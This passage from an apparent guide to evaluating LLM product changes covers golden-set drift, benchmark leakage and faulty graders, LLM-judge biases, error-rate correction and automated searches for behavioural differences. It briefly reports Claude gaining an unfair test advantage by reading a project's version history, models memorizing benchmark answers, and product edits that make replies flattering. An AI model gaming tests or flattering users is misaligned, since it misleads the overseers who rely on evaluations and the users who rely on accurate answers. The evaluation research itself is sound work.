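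Two people also graded 60 of the assistant's replies without seeing the gate's verdicts. Their agreement with the gate, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17 and 0.00, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Speed explains most of the disagreement, since 16 of the gate's 20 rejections in the sample were for slow replies, which the graders couldn't detect from the text. It is more worrying that a judge rejected nine of the 40 replies the gate accepted, for faults such as cut-off text and invented product features. The judge may have been wrong about some, but the gate had no check that would reliably find either fault.

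### When users start asking for other things

Golden sets also go out of date when nobody edits them. The most gradual cause is data drift, in which real traffic changes until the proportions in the set no longer match it.

When a golden set's mix of cases differs from real traffic, its overall score can rise even though an edit makes the product worse for users. Suppose a set has 50 ordinary cases and 50 hard ones, and an edit changes the pass rate from 98% to 94% on the ordinary cases and from 70% to 80% on the hard ones. The overall score rises from 84% to 87%. But if 95% of real requests are ordinary, the pass rate on real requests falls from 96.6% to 93.3%. If the team knows what share of traffic each type of case represents, it can correct for this by weighting the scores by those shares, without changing the set.

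*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft estimates the share of each kind of request to an assistant in its office software, where privacy rules stop the developers from reading what users write. A language model inside the protected system labels each request on 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent and the expected output, and only the labels leave the system. The older test sets were made by hand over the product's lifetime to cover its functions, not to match how often people use them.

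To compare a test set with traffic on one dimension, the method measures the distance between the two sets of proportions. It then shuffles the test set's proportions among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score is 1 minus the real distance divided by the shuffled average. If the real distance is 0.2 and the shuffled average is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The score is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when they are no closer than a random shuffle would be on average. The method combines the dimensions in a weighted average that gives intent more influence than, for example, formality.

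Levit and colleagues report a score of about 0.9 for test requests that a language model writes to match the traffic statistics, but these requests match only on the dimensions that somebody defined. A set with the same number of cases in every category scores exactly 0 unless traffic is also evenly spread, because shuffling equal shares leaves them unchanged. Many handmade sets are balanced on purpose so that rare but serious requests get enough cases. A low score is a reason to reweight such a set, but not necessarily to replace it.

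### When the agreed answer expires

Concept drift makes some stored answers wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such answers in five public sets of factual questions. They picked the questions whose answers can change over time, searched the web for the current answers, and compared these with the stored ones. One stored answer still named China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

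By July 2025, the stored answer was out of date for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and 64% in BoolQ. The shares for the whole sets are lower, because they also contain questions with permanent answers. When people checked 105 of the search process's answers, about 90% matched the evidence it had found, so some of the apparent errors in the stored answers are probably search errors. Age explains little of the difference between the sets, since BoolQ and Natural Questions both date from 2019.

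Expired answers in a golden set bias scores against the more up-to-date model. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the label was out of date. This happened on 8% to 14% of the time-sensitive questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% to 24% for GPT-4o mini. A team comparing the two models on such questions would underestimate GPT-4o mini's advantage, and the same bias can make a model upgrade look like a regression.

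One precaution is to store the source document with the question, so that the correct answer is whatever the document supports. The case then never goes out of date as a test of reading, but it no longer tests whether the product retrieves the current document. That needs a separate check with a review deadline.

### When cases leak or prompts adapt to them

A golden set predicts behavior on new inputs only if nobody has prepared the product for those particular cases. Public sets are vulnerable because model developers train on text from the web, which may include the questions and their answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends building cases from internal data or from material newer than the model's training data. Even when the cases are private, the test environment can leak information. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by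 reading the project's version history, which contained work from earlier attempts at the same task.

Teams can also fit their prompts to the golden set without intending to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 100 cases, and each version would pass 90% of new inputs. Chance moves each score by about 3 points. If the versions fail on unrelated cases, the best of the 20 will score about 95.6% on average. The team will choose that version and believe it has gained more than five points, but the version will do no better than the others on new inputs. The effect is smaller when the versions fail on the same cases, but it grows with every round of editing.

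Golden cases lose their value when the team tunes the product against them. Cases kept out of tuning avoid this, but they lose their value in the same way if the team checks them after each edit and makes further changes based on the results.

### When scores saturate and the remaining failures are the test's fault

As a product improves, it passes almost everything in its golden set. That is the aim of a regression test, but a set of ability tests can then no longer detect progress. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review tools. Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, so it built new tests.

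Saturation also makes a failure less likely to indicate a problem with the product. Suppose that 5% of cases have a faulty reference answer or grader that fails correct replies. If the product fails 40% of the sound cases, the faulty ones cause about 12% of all failures. Once it fails only 2% of the sound cases, the faulty ones cause about 72%, even though their number hasn't changed.

Several well-known tests have had such faults. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected the errors and ran the model in a less restrictive program, the score rose to 95%. The research organization METR found tasks that told models to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it, which penalized models for following the instructions.

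In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder both cover. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the set no longer measured coding ability.

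OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the other 362. Still, after the audit it seems likely that many of the tasks that leading models still failed were unfair rather than hard. Anthropic's guide, by contrast, says that these models were nearing saturation at just over 80% and that only the hardest tasks remained. Leakage makes the unfair tests a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. On those problems, a pass may be better evidence of memorization than of skill.

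A team's own set has the same weakness on a smaller scale, and reading the failures is the only reliable way to find it. If a case fails but the reply looks right, somebody should check the stored answer before concluding that the new version is at fault.

### Renewing the set

Replacing old cases with new ones helps keep a golden set current, but scores on different sets aren't comparable. In the four-week study of the release gate, the set grew from 59 to 133 cases as the team added harder questions, and the share of completed tasks gradually fell. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* attributes the decline to the harder questions. That is plausible, but the product was changing at the same time, and the data aren't enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

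When a team renews its golden set, it can still compare versions by running the old version on the new cases as well as the new one. Suppose the old version scored 92% on the old set, and on the new set it scores 84% and the new version scores 87%. The published scores fall from 92% to 87%, but the new version is 3 points better on the cases that now matter. This requires one extra test run at each renewal.

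Some teams keep a fixed core of cases and replace the rest in stages, so that they can always compare part of the score over a long period. The core still goes out of date, covering less and less of what users do, so it should test the behaviors least likely to change, such as refusing to disclose other people's data.

Both approaches require an old version that still runs. Once the provider retires the model, a team has only the replies it stored. Those replies answer the old questions, so they can't show how the old version would have done on the new ones.

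## Using a language model to judge the old version against the new

While the old version still runs, a team can give both versions the same input and ask a language model to judge which reply is better. This requires no stored answer that can go out of date. But the model's choice can also depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as which reply it reads first.

### How the comparison works

The team runs a set of inputs through both versions. For each input, it gives the judge the two replies and a written criterion, such as which reply answers the customer's question more accurately. The replies are labeled A and B, with nothing to show which version wrote them, and the judge can answer A, B or tie. The team then asks again with the replies in the opposite order. A reply wins if the judge picks it both times. Otherwise the team counts a tie.

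Suppose the new version wins on 150 of 400 inputs, loses on 110 and ties on 140. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is (150 + 70)/400 = 55%. The scores of 1, 0.5 or 0 for each input have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02 and the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59%. The judge probably prefers the new version. Detecting a true win rate of 52% with 80% power would take about 3,100 inputs.

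Several judgments of the same input aren't independent evidence. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five judges who all evaluated the same pairs of replies. The 95% intervals that treated every judgment as independent contained the true win rate only 83% to 84% of the time. Grouping the judgments by input raised this to about 95%.

The judge should also be allowed to call a tie. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a judge has to pick a winner, its answers can't be used to work out how many pairs were really equal. A forced-choice win rate of 50% could mean that an edit changed nothing, or that it made half the replies much better and the other half much worse. These two cases can have the same win rate even when ties are allowed, so a team should report wins, losses and ties separately.

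### Grading each reply alone

A judge can instead grade each reply by itself, for example as pass or fail. This is the better method for firm rules. If both versions reveal a customer's address, it doesn't matter which reply the judge prefers. Single grades also show when both versions are bad. The team can store and reuse them, so comparing ten versions takes ten sets of grades, while comparing every pair takes 45 sets of judgments.

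Comparing two replies can reveal differences too small to change a grade. Grades given to single replies also depend on the judge. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had judges grade whether answers were faithful to the retrieved documents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different absolute grades but ranked the main system designs in the same order. On 220 examples, grades from a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, correlated at only 0.44 with those from GPT-5.1. A team that changes its judge between releases therefore has to regrade the old version's replies, or it may mistake a stricter judge for a worse product.

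### Position

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The table covers only the pairs where the order changed the verdict.

| Judge | Pairs affected by order | Picked the first summary both times | Picked the second summary both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
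| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The researchers also estimated how strongly each judge favored a position. Leaving out ties, they estimated the odds that a judge would pick the second of two equally good summaries at about 110 to 1 for Haiku 4.5 and 3 to 1 for GPT-4o mini. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

Position bias also depends on the task. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 judges on answers to factual questions and found almost no position bias in Haiku 4.5. The two studies used different prompts as well as different texts, so it is unclear which caused the difference in results. Either way, a team has to measure its judge's position bias on its own replies rather than look it up.

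Running both orders keeps position bias from favoring either version, but it makes the judge less sensitive. A judge that nearly always picks the second reply will do so even when the first is somewhat better, so most pairs end in ties. Liu and colleagues show that when two replies are close in quality, averaging the two orders shrinks the judge's response to a difference to about 1 − D² of what it would be without the bias, where D is the probability of picking the first of two equally good replies minus the probability of picking the second. If a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the response is only 36% as strong.

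The averaged scores also vary less, which makes up for part of the loss. If the two verdicts on a pair are otherwise independent, the team needs about 1/(1 − D²) times as many inputs, or 2.8 times in this example. For Haiku 4.5 on the news summaries, the same calculation gives a factor of almost 30. Most judges are much less affected. Among the 15 that Liu and colleagues examined after averaging, the median kept 93% of its sensitivity, though Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%.

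A team can estimate how strongly a judge prefers the new reply by averaging the log odds from the two presentation orders. The odds are the probability of picking a reply divided by the probability of not picking it. Suppose a judge picks the new reply 95% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. The plain average is 57.5%. The log odds are 2.94 and −1.39, which average 0.78, or a win rate of 69%. The judge would have picked the new reply at roughly that rate without position bias, provided the gap in quality is similar on every input.

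### Length

Xu and colleagues measured the judges' bias toward elaboration by building answers from true and false statements, so they knew which answers were best. To some answers they added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. GPT-4o mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content. It marked down answers padded with obvious filler, so length alone doesn't explain the bias.

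In the table, a positive number under elaboration means the judge favored elaborated answers, and a positive number under position means it favored the first answer. Both are in log odds. The last column is the share of the five best of 30 answers that the judge's choices identified without any correction.

| Judge | Elaboration | Position | Best answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | +0.35 | 50% |
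| GPT-4o mini | +0.98 | −0.84 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 93% |

The inexpensive judges that teams are most likely to use on thousands of replies tended to favor elaboration most strongly, although Haiku 4.5 slightly favored brevity. The stronger models identified all the best answers, but the researchers tested each model on only one to three sets of answers. The elaboration figures also depend on an assumption about quality, so they are more useful for comparing judges than as exact measurements.

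A judge's preference for longer replies isn't always a fault. GPT-4o mini judged 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test in which people had agreed on the better answer in each pair. On ordinary pairs, it chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was better in 56% of them. Other pairs were designed to make the worse answer look more attractive. In one group of these, it chose the longer answer 40% of the time, though the longer answer was better in only 13% of them.

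### The judge's own model family

Several studies have found that language models prefer their own replies. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question how much of this is self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and would then often pick a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. As a control, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

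On one reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30% of being better than a correct one. This was 6.5 points lower than the control, the probability it gave other models' wrong answers, so it showed no self-preference. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 43.5%, which was 22.9 points above the control and still a large bias. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies, about half of the results remained statistically significant. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

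If a team changes only the prompt, the same model writes both replies, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't favor either one. That preference becomes a problem when a team replaces one company's model with another's. Liu and colleagues show that if every judge belongs to one of the two families, it is impossible to tell from the verdicts how much is due to quality and how much to family preference. An even split could mean that the replies are equally good and the judges impartial, or that one reply is better and two judges each favor their own family. A judge from a third company avoids this ambiguity. In their data, accounting for family alone hardly improved predictions of the judges' choices, so the effect may be small in practice.

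### Language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven judges compare a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guessing. The gaps were largest in subjects such as business and psychology and smallest in mathematics.

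When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most judges favored the English answer if the question was in English. If the question was in the other language, the preference varied by judge. An edit that makes a product answer in English more often could therefore win a comparison for that reason alone. An edit that harms the product's Yoruba replies might go unnoticed, because the judge can't tell good ones from bad ones. These results are mostly averages over both answer orders, so they also show that swapping the order doesn't remove language bias.

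### What comparisons alone can't separate

Swapping removes the directional effect of position because position belongs to the place where a reply appears. Length, authorship and language belong to the reply and move with it. Xu and colleagues write the log odds that the judge picks reply A over reply B as

(quality of A − quality of B) + taste × (feature of A − feature of B) + position

Here the feature might be elaboration, and taste is how much the judge likes it. Swapping the replies makes the position effect favor the other one, so the effect cancels when the versions are compared across both orders. The taste term applies to the same reply in both orders, so it does not cancel. In their experiments, a majority vote over both orders identified 61% of the best answers, the same share as without the vote.

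Suppose every reply from the new version is more elaborate than the old one, and the judge picks the new reply with log odds of 0.4, or about 60% of the time. The new replies might be better by 0.4 and the judge unbiased. They might be equally good, with the judge biased toward elaboration by 0.4. Or they might be worse by 0.4, with a bias of 0.8. The expected verdicts are the same in all three cases. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can distinguish these cases if each reply has its own unknown quality and a fixed feature. In 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about the judge's bias.

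Methods that claim to remove length bias from such data therefore depend on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. When the assumption is wrong, the correction makes the results worse. On news summaries, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, it lowered the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

A team can measure how much the judge favors elaborate replies by having it compare two versions of the same content. The team could take 200 of the old version's replies, make a more elaborate copy of each without adding anything useful, and ask the judge to choose between each reply and its copy. Since the quality is the same, any preference comes from the judge's taste. If the elaborate copies win 60% of the time and the new version's similarly elaborate replies win 62%, there is little evidence that the new version is better. The method depends on the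 added text really being useless, which some readers might dispute.

The other way is to get labels from people or a trusted stronger judge. Xu and colleagues apply a length correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction, but even with 40, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length really was misleading.

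Trusted labels are also necessary because judges can differ from people for reasons nobody has identified. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with the options shown in both orders, and found that removing position effects didn't by itself make the judges agree with human preferences. Combining the judges' verdicts with a few human comparisons produced rankings close to the human ones. The method gives the human data more weight when the judges' shared preferences predict that data poorly.

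### Correcting a judge's error rate

If a judge decides whether each reply shows some behavior, a team can measure its mistakes and correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of replies with the behavior that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of replies without it that the judge leaves alone. The observed rate of flags is the true rate times sensitivity, plus the rate of unaffected replies times (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives

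true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula works only if its denominator is positive, which means the judge does better than chance. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set that the judge also grades. The confidence interval then has to account for the uncertainty in both estimates as well as in the observed rate.

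Lee and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 graded replies and 200 calibration labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect most regressions. The calibration and test examples were drawn at random from the same data, so the judge was bound to make similar mistakes on both.

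If a team has people label replies anyway, it could skip the judge and estimate the rate from their labels. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to make the estimate more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before a corrected judge with unlimited replies can be more precise than the human labels alone, even when the true rate is 50%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

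### How judge errors raise the number of trials

Judge errors multiply the difference in pass rate between two versions by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the share of good replies the judge accepts minus the share of bad replies it accepts. If a judge accepts 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, a fall in the true pass rate from 95% to 90% appears as a fall from 87% to 84%. Detecting it takes about 2,160 trials per version, five times as many as with a perfect judge.

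Rare behaviors are much harder. The table shows what it takes to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with different judges.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate, old and new | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.10% and 0.20% | 23,500 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.08% and 0.16% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.18% and 0.26% | 54,000 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.10% and 1.20% | 182,000 |
| 80% | 99% | 1.08% and 1.16% | 278,000 |

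If 0.1% of replies are real cases, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity wrongly flags about ten harmless replies in every 1,000 and catches less than one real case on average. If the new version doubles the rate of real cases to 0.2%, the share of replies flagged rises only from 1.08% to 1.16%. The false flags multiply the number of trials needed to detect that doubling, whereas the missed cases add little to it.

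Calibration doesn't solve this. If people label 1,000 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flags ten, its false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the judge then flags 1.08% of replies, the true rate of harmful replies could be anywhere from zero to 0.7%. To estimate the true rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 240,000 harmless replies.

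If the false-flag rate is the same for both versions, the team doesn't need to know it, because it cancels when one version's flag rate is subtracted from the other's. But if the new version's style raises the false-flag rate from 1.00% to 1.08%, flags increase as much as they would if the behavior had doubled. Running more trials would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Having people read the flagged replies is usually better. If they can reliably reject the false flags, the combined process has about 80% sensitivity and nearly 100% specificity, so the team needs about 29,400 trials per version. The judge would flag about 660 replies in all, about 70 of them correctly. Reading all 660 would take a day or two and give the team examples of what went wrong.

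### A judge that shares the fault

Suppose an edit makes a product flatter its users and get more facts wrong, and the judge is biased toward flattery. People who checked the facts would prefer the new replies only 40% of the time, which is log odds of −0.4. If the judge's bias adds 0.8 to the log odds, it picks the new replies 60% of the time. The team sees an improvement, and a larger test makes the result look more certain. Swapping the order of the replies doesn't remove the bias, and neither does using a panel of judges that share it. Xu and colleagues studied elaboration, not flattery, but their argument applies to any feature of a reply that a judge favors.

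Correcting for the judge's error rate can also fail if that rate differs between versions. Suppose a team calibrates its judge on the old version, where the judge flags 90% of wrong replies and 10% of right ones. The old version is wrong 10% of the time, so the judge flags 18% of its replies. The new version is wrong 15% of the time but adds praise to its wrong replies, and the judge flags only 60% of them, so it flags 17.5% of replies overall. The correction converts this to an estimated error rate of 9.4%, and the team reports an improvement when the error rate has risen by half.

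To catch this, the team has to label some of the *new* version's replies. In a sample of 200, about 30 would be wrong, and the judge would have caught about 18 of those instead of the expected 27. Labelers should check the facts, because if they only say which reply they like, they may favor flattery too.

The team can also ask the judge which reply flatters the user more, instead of which reply is better. An overall verdict reflects everything the judge favors, which may include flattery. But a judge that favors flattery may still recognize it when asked. The answer doesn't settle whether the change is a regression, but it can show that the product has become more flattering, and the team can then decide whether they want that.

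A judge may also be bad at recognizing flattery, perhaps because it treats praise as ordinary politeness. A team can test this by adding a sentence of unearned praise to 100 neutral replies and asking the judge which version of each flatters more. The team should also include pairs that differ only in harmless wording, to measure how often the judge reports flattery that isn't there.

A judge that often misses flattery is less of a problem than one that prefers it. If a judge flags only 30% of flattering replies and 1% of the others, a rise in flattery from 5% to 10% raises the share of replies flagged from 2.5% to 3.9%. Detecting that rise takes about 2,300 trials per version, instead of 430 with a perfect judge. This is expensive but possible, provided the judge recognizes flattery equally well in both versions. If the judge prefers flattering replies, running more trials won't correct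 its answer to "which is better?" The descriptive question has a different weakness, because someone has to suspect flattery before they can ask about it.

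## Searching for differences nobody listed in advance

A fixed test measures only what its author thought to check. If a golden case checks the amount of a refund, a version that gives the right amount and then lectures the customer about overspending will pass. The team can add a check for lectures, but only after somebody has noticed one. To find changes that nobody suspects, a team can run both versions on many inputs and ask a language model to describe how the replies differ.

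A language model asked to find a difference will usually report one, whether or not it is real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers had language models look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the searching models relied on their own judgment, the estimated share of false patterns ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the search method.

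### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) combine the search with a statistical test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They first sort a large collection of prompts into groups by subject. Both versions then answer the same prompts with the same settings.

For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each version and describes in at most 100 words how they differ. A less expensive model then tests the description on prompts from the same group that GPT-5 never saw. It reads the description and one reply, with no label showing which version wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the old version. If the old version mentioned the weather by chance in three of its 20 replies, GPT-5 may propose that as a difference, but it won't help the second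 model tell which version wrote a new reply.

The researchers summarize the scores as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the old version scores higher than one from the new. An AUC of 0.5 means the description is useless for telling the versions apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A standard rank test turns the scores into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the description were useless. A language model then summarizes the recurring themes in the descriptions that pass.

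### Controlling the share of false discoveries

With 135 groups of prompts and a 5% limit on each p-value, about seven useless descriptions would pass by chance even if the versions were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted descriptions that are false. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank divided by the number of descriptions, multiplied by the target rate. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that description and every one before it in the list.

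Here is an invented example with ten proposals and a target rate of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.22 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

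The procedure accepts four proposals, including the one at rank 3, because rank 4 is within its limit. This works because, if all ten proposals were false, a cutoff of 0.02 would accept 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 of them on average, which is 5% of the four accepted. Accepting every proposal with a p-value below 0.05 would have let in six, with no such guarantee. Requiring p-values below 0.005 would have made even one false discovery unlikely, but would have accepted only one proposal.

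The guarantee holds on average, so if a search accepts 41 proposals at a 5% rate, the team should expect about two of them to be false, without knowing which. When there are no real differences, the procedure accepts any proposals in at most 5% of searches.

Madras and colleagues note that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail when the tests depend on one another in arbitrary ways, as they might if a search tests several overlapping proposals on the same replies. Pope and colleagues test each proposal on a separate group of prompts, so this is probably a small problem for them. Madras and colleagues replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is like the amount a bettor holds after staking $1 against the claim that there is no difference. If the claim is true, that amount is at most $1 on average. With ten proposals and a 5% target, the method accepts a single proposal if its bet has grown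 to at least $200, or two if both have reached at least $100. The method's guarantee holds however the proposals are related.

Adding this test to the searches brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% that Madras and colleagues had targeted. It also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries, partly because half the queries went to testing instead of searching.

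### Planted personas

To check that their method finds real changes, Pope and colleagues made 36 altered versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by adding an instruction to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, a Hindu or someone interested in music. A product team makes the same kind of change when it edits a system prompt. They ran the search four times for each persona, using prompts about the other 35 personas' subjects, so the music lover was tested with questions about immigration or mathematics but not music.

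In every run, at least one of the 35 off-target groups produced an accepted description that matched the planted persona. This criterion is lenient, because if the judge that compared descriptions with personas wrongly reported a match 5% of the time, 83% of runs would succeed by chance. The average share of groups that revealed the persona is more informative. It was 65%, far more than such errors would produce. In a sample of 60 descriptions, two of the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, and the judge agreed with them about as often.

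Some personas were easier to find than others. A wish to influence the world showed up in 88% of the off-target groups, support for gun rights in 46%, and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. The researchers suggest that the model tended to avoid expressing opposition to LGBTQ rights, and that support for gun rights came out only in response to a related question.

### Three modified models

They then compared three open models with modified versions. For reasoning distillation, they used a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, they changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly. For unlearning, they used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

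The search used three sets of prompts. Persona contains questions about whether the model would make particular statements about its values and personality, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. The table shows the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

| Change | Persona (135 proposals) | BOLD (50 proposals) | TruthfulQA (15 proposals) |
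|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also stayed on topic more, described itself as an AI without personal goals, and rejected harmful suggestions more consistently. The training was meant to improve its reasoning, so the change in its stated values was a side effect.

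Knowledge editing gives the best argument for an open-ended search. On the standard yes-or-no version of the Persona test, the edits changed the model's probability of agreeing by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. But in longer replies, the edited model turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires, brought up the politics of Albania and Belarus, and described film actors as political exiles. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question about where a man had lived. The researchers suspect that this edit affected unrelated replies, but they didn't test that by removing it.

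The model trained to forget Harry Potter produced no accepted differences on Persona in any run. On BOLD, the accepted differences included more unfinished sentences and more factual errors, but none mentioned Harry Potter. The null result on Persona is reassuring about false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that the model's stated values hadn't changed, because the test can miss real differences. Each proposed difference got 400 judgments, 200 for each version. If only one of 135 proposed differences were real and the judge recognized the behavior perfectly, the test would have 80% power to detect a rise from 5% of replies to about 18%, but only about 7% power to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

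### VibeCheck and Report Cards

The accepted descriptions don't show whether users would care about the differences. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for differences that also predict which reply people prefer. GPT-4o reads pairs of replies to the same prompts and proposes scales on which they differ, such as from formal to friendly. Two inexpensive judge models compare the replies in each pair on each scale, and the program drops scales on which the judges rarely agree or the tested models hardly differ. It then returns to the pairs whose replies the remaining scales don't distinguish and looks for new scales.

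On votes from Chatbot Arena, the scales found by the search identified which reply came from Llama 3 70B and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus about 80% of the time. They predicted users' preferences about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A baseline of ten generic scales written by GPT-4o identified the model only 72% of the time but predicted preferences just as well.

VibeCheck also missed some known differences. It did not find that GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts, which people had noticed when comparing the model's answers with human ones. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs can produce different scales, and that a scale that predicts preference may not cause that preference. Pope and colleagues criticize VibeCheck for not controlling the contexts it compares, which is only partly fair because it does compare replies to the same prompt. Its clearer weakness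 is that it does not control false discoveries.

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to summarize one model's strengths and weaknesses in a subject. In the test of these summaries, another language model reads two of them and two models' answers to three questions, then guesses which summary belongs to which answers. It guessed correctly 62% to 75% of the time on seven academic subjects. A simple rule that matched the better answers to the model with the better overall score was at most three points less accurate. Volunteers rated the summaries above 4 out of 5 on average for clarity, relevance and informativeness.

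Such summaries help someone choosing a model, but they are a poor way to find regressions. The model writing each summary doesn't see the other version's replies, so it may not mention the point on which the versions differ. Both summaries might describe a good grasp of Newton's laws and leave out that one version had stopped giving units.

### What a search can miss

A planted persona is much easier to find than the side effects of most prompt edits, because the model is instructed to adopt it in every reply. The accepted descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94 in the persona experiment, compared with between 0.63 and 0.74 for the edited and distilled models and below 0.6 for the model trained to forget Harry Potter. The perfect recovery rate therefore shows that the method works on large changes.

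A search also can't find a behavior that the prompts don't bring out. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman, using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Neither of the two search methods they tried found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its replies to those prompts. Both methods instead reported that the replies had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but not the change the researchers were looking for.

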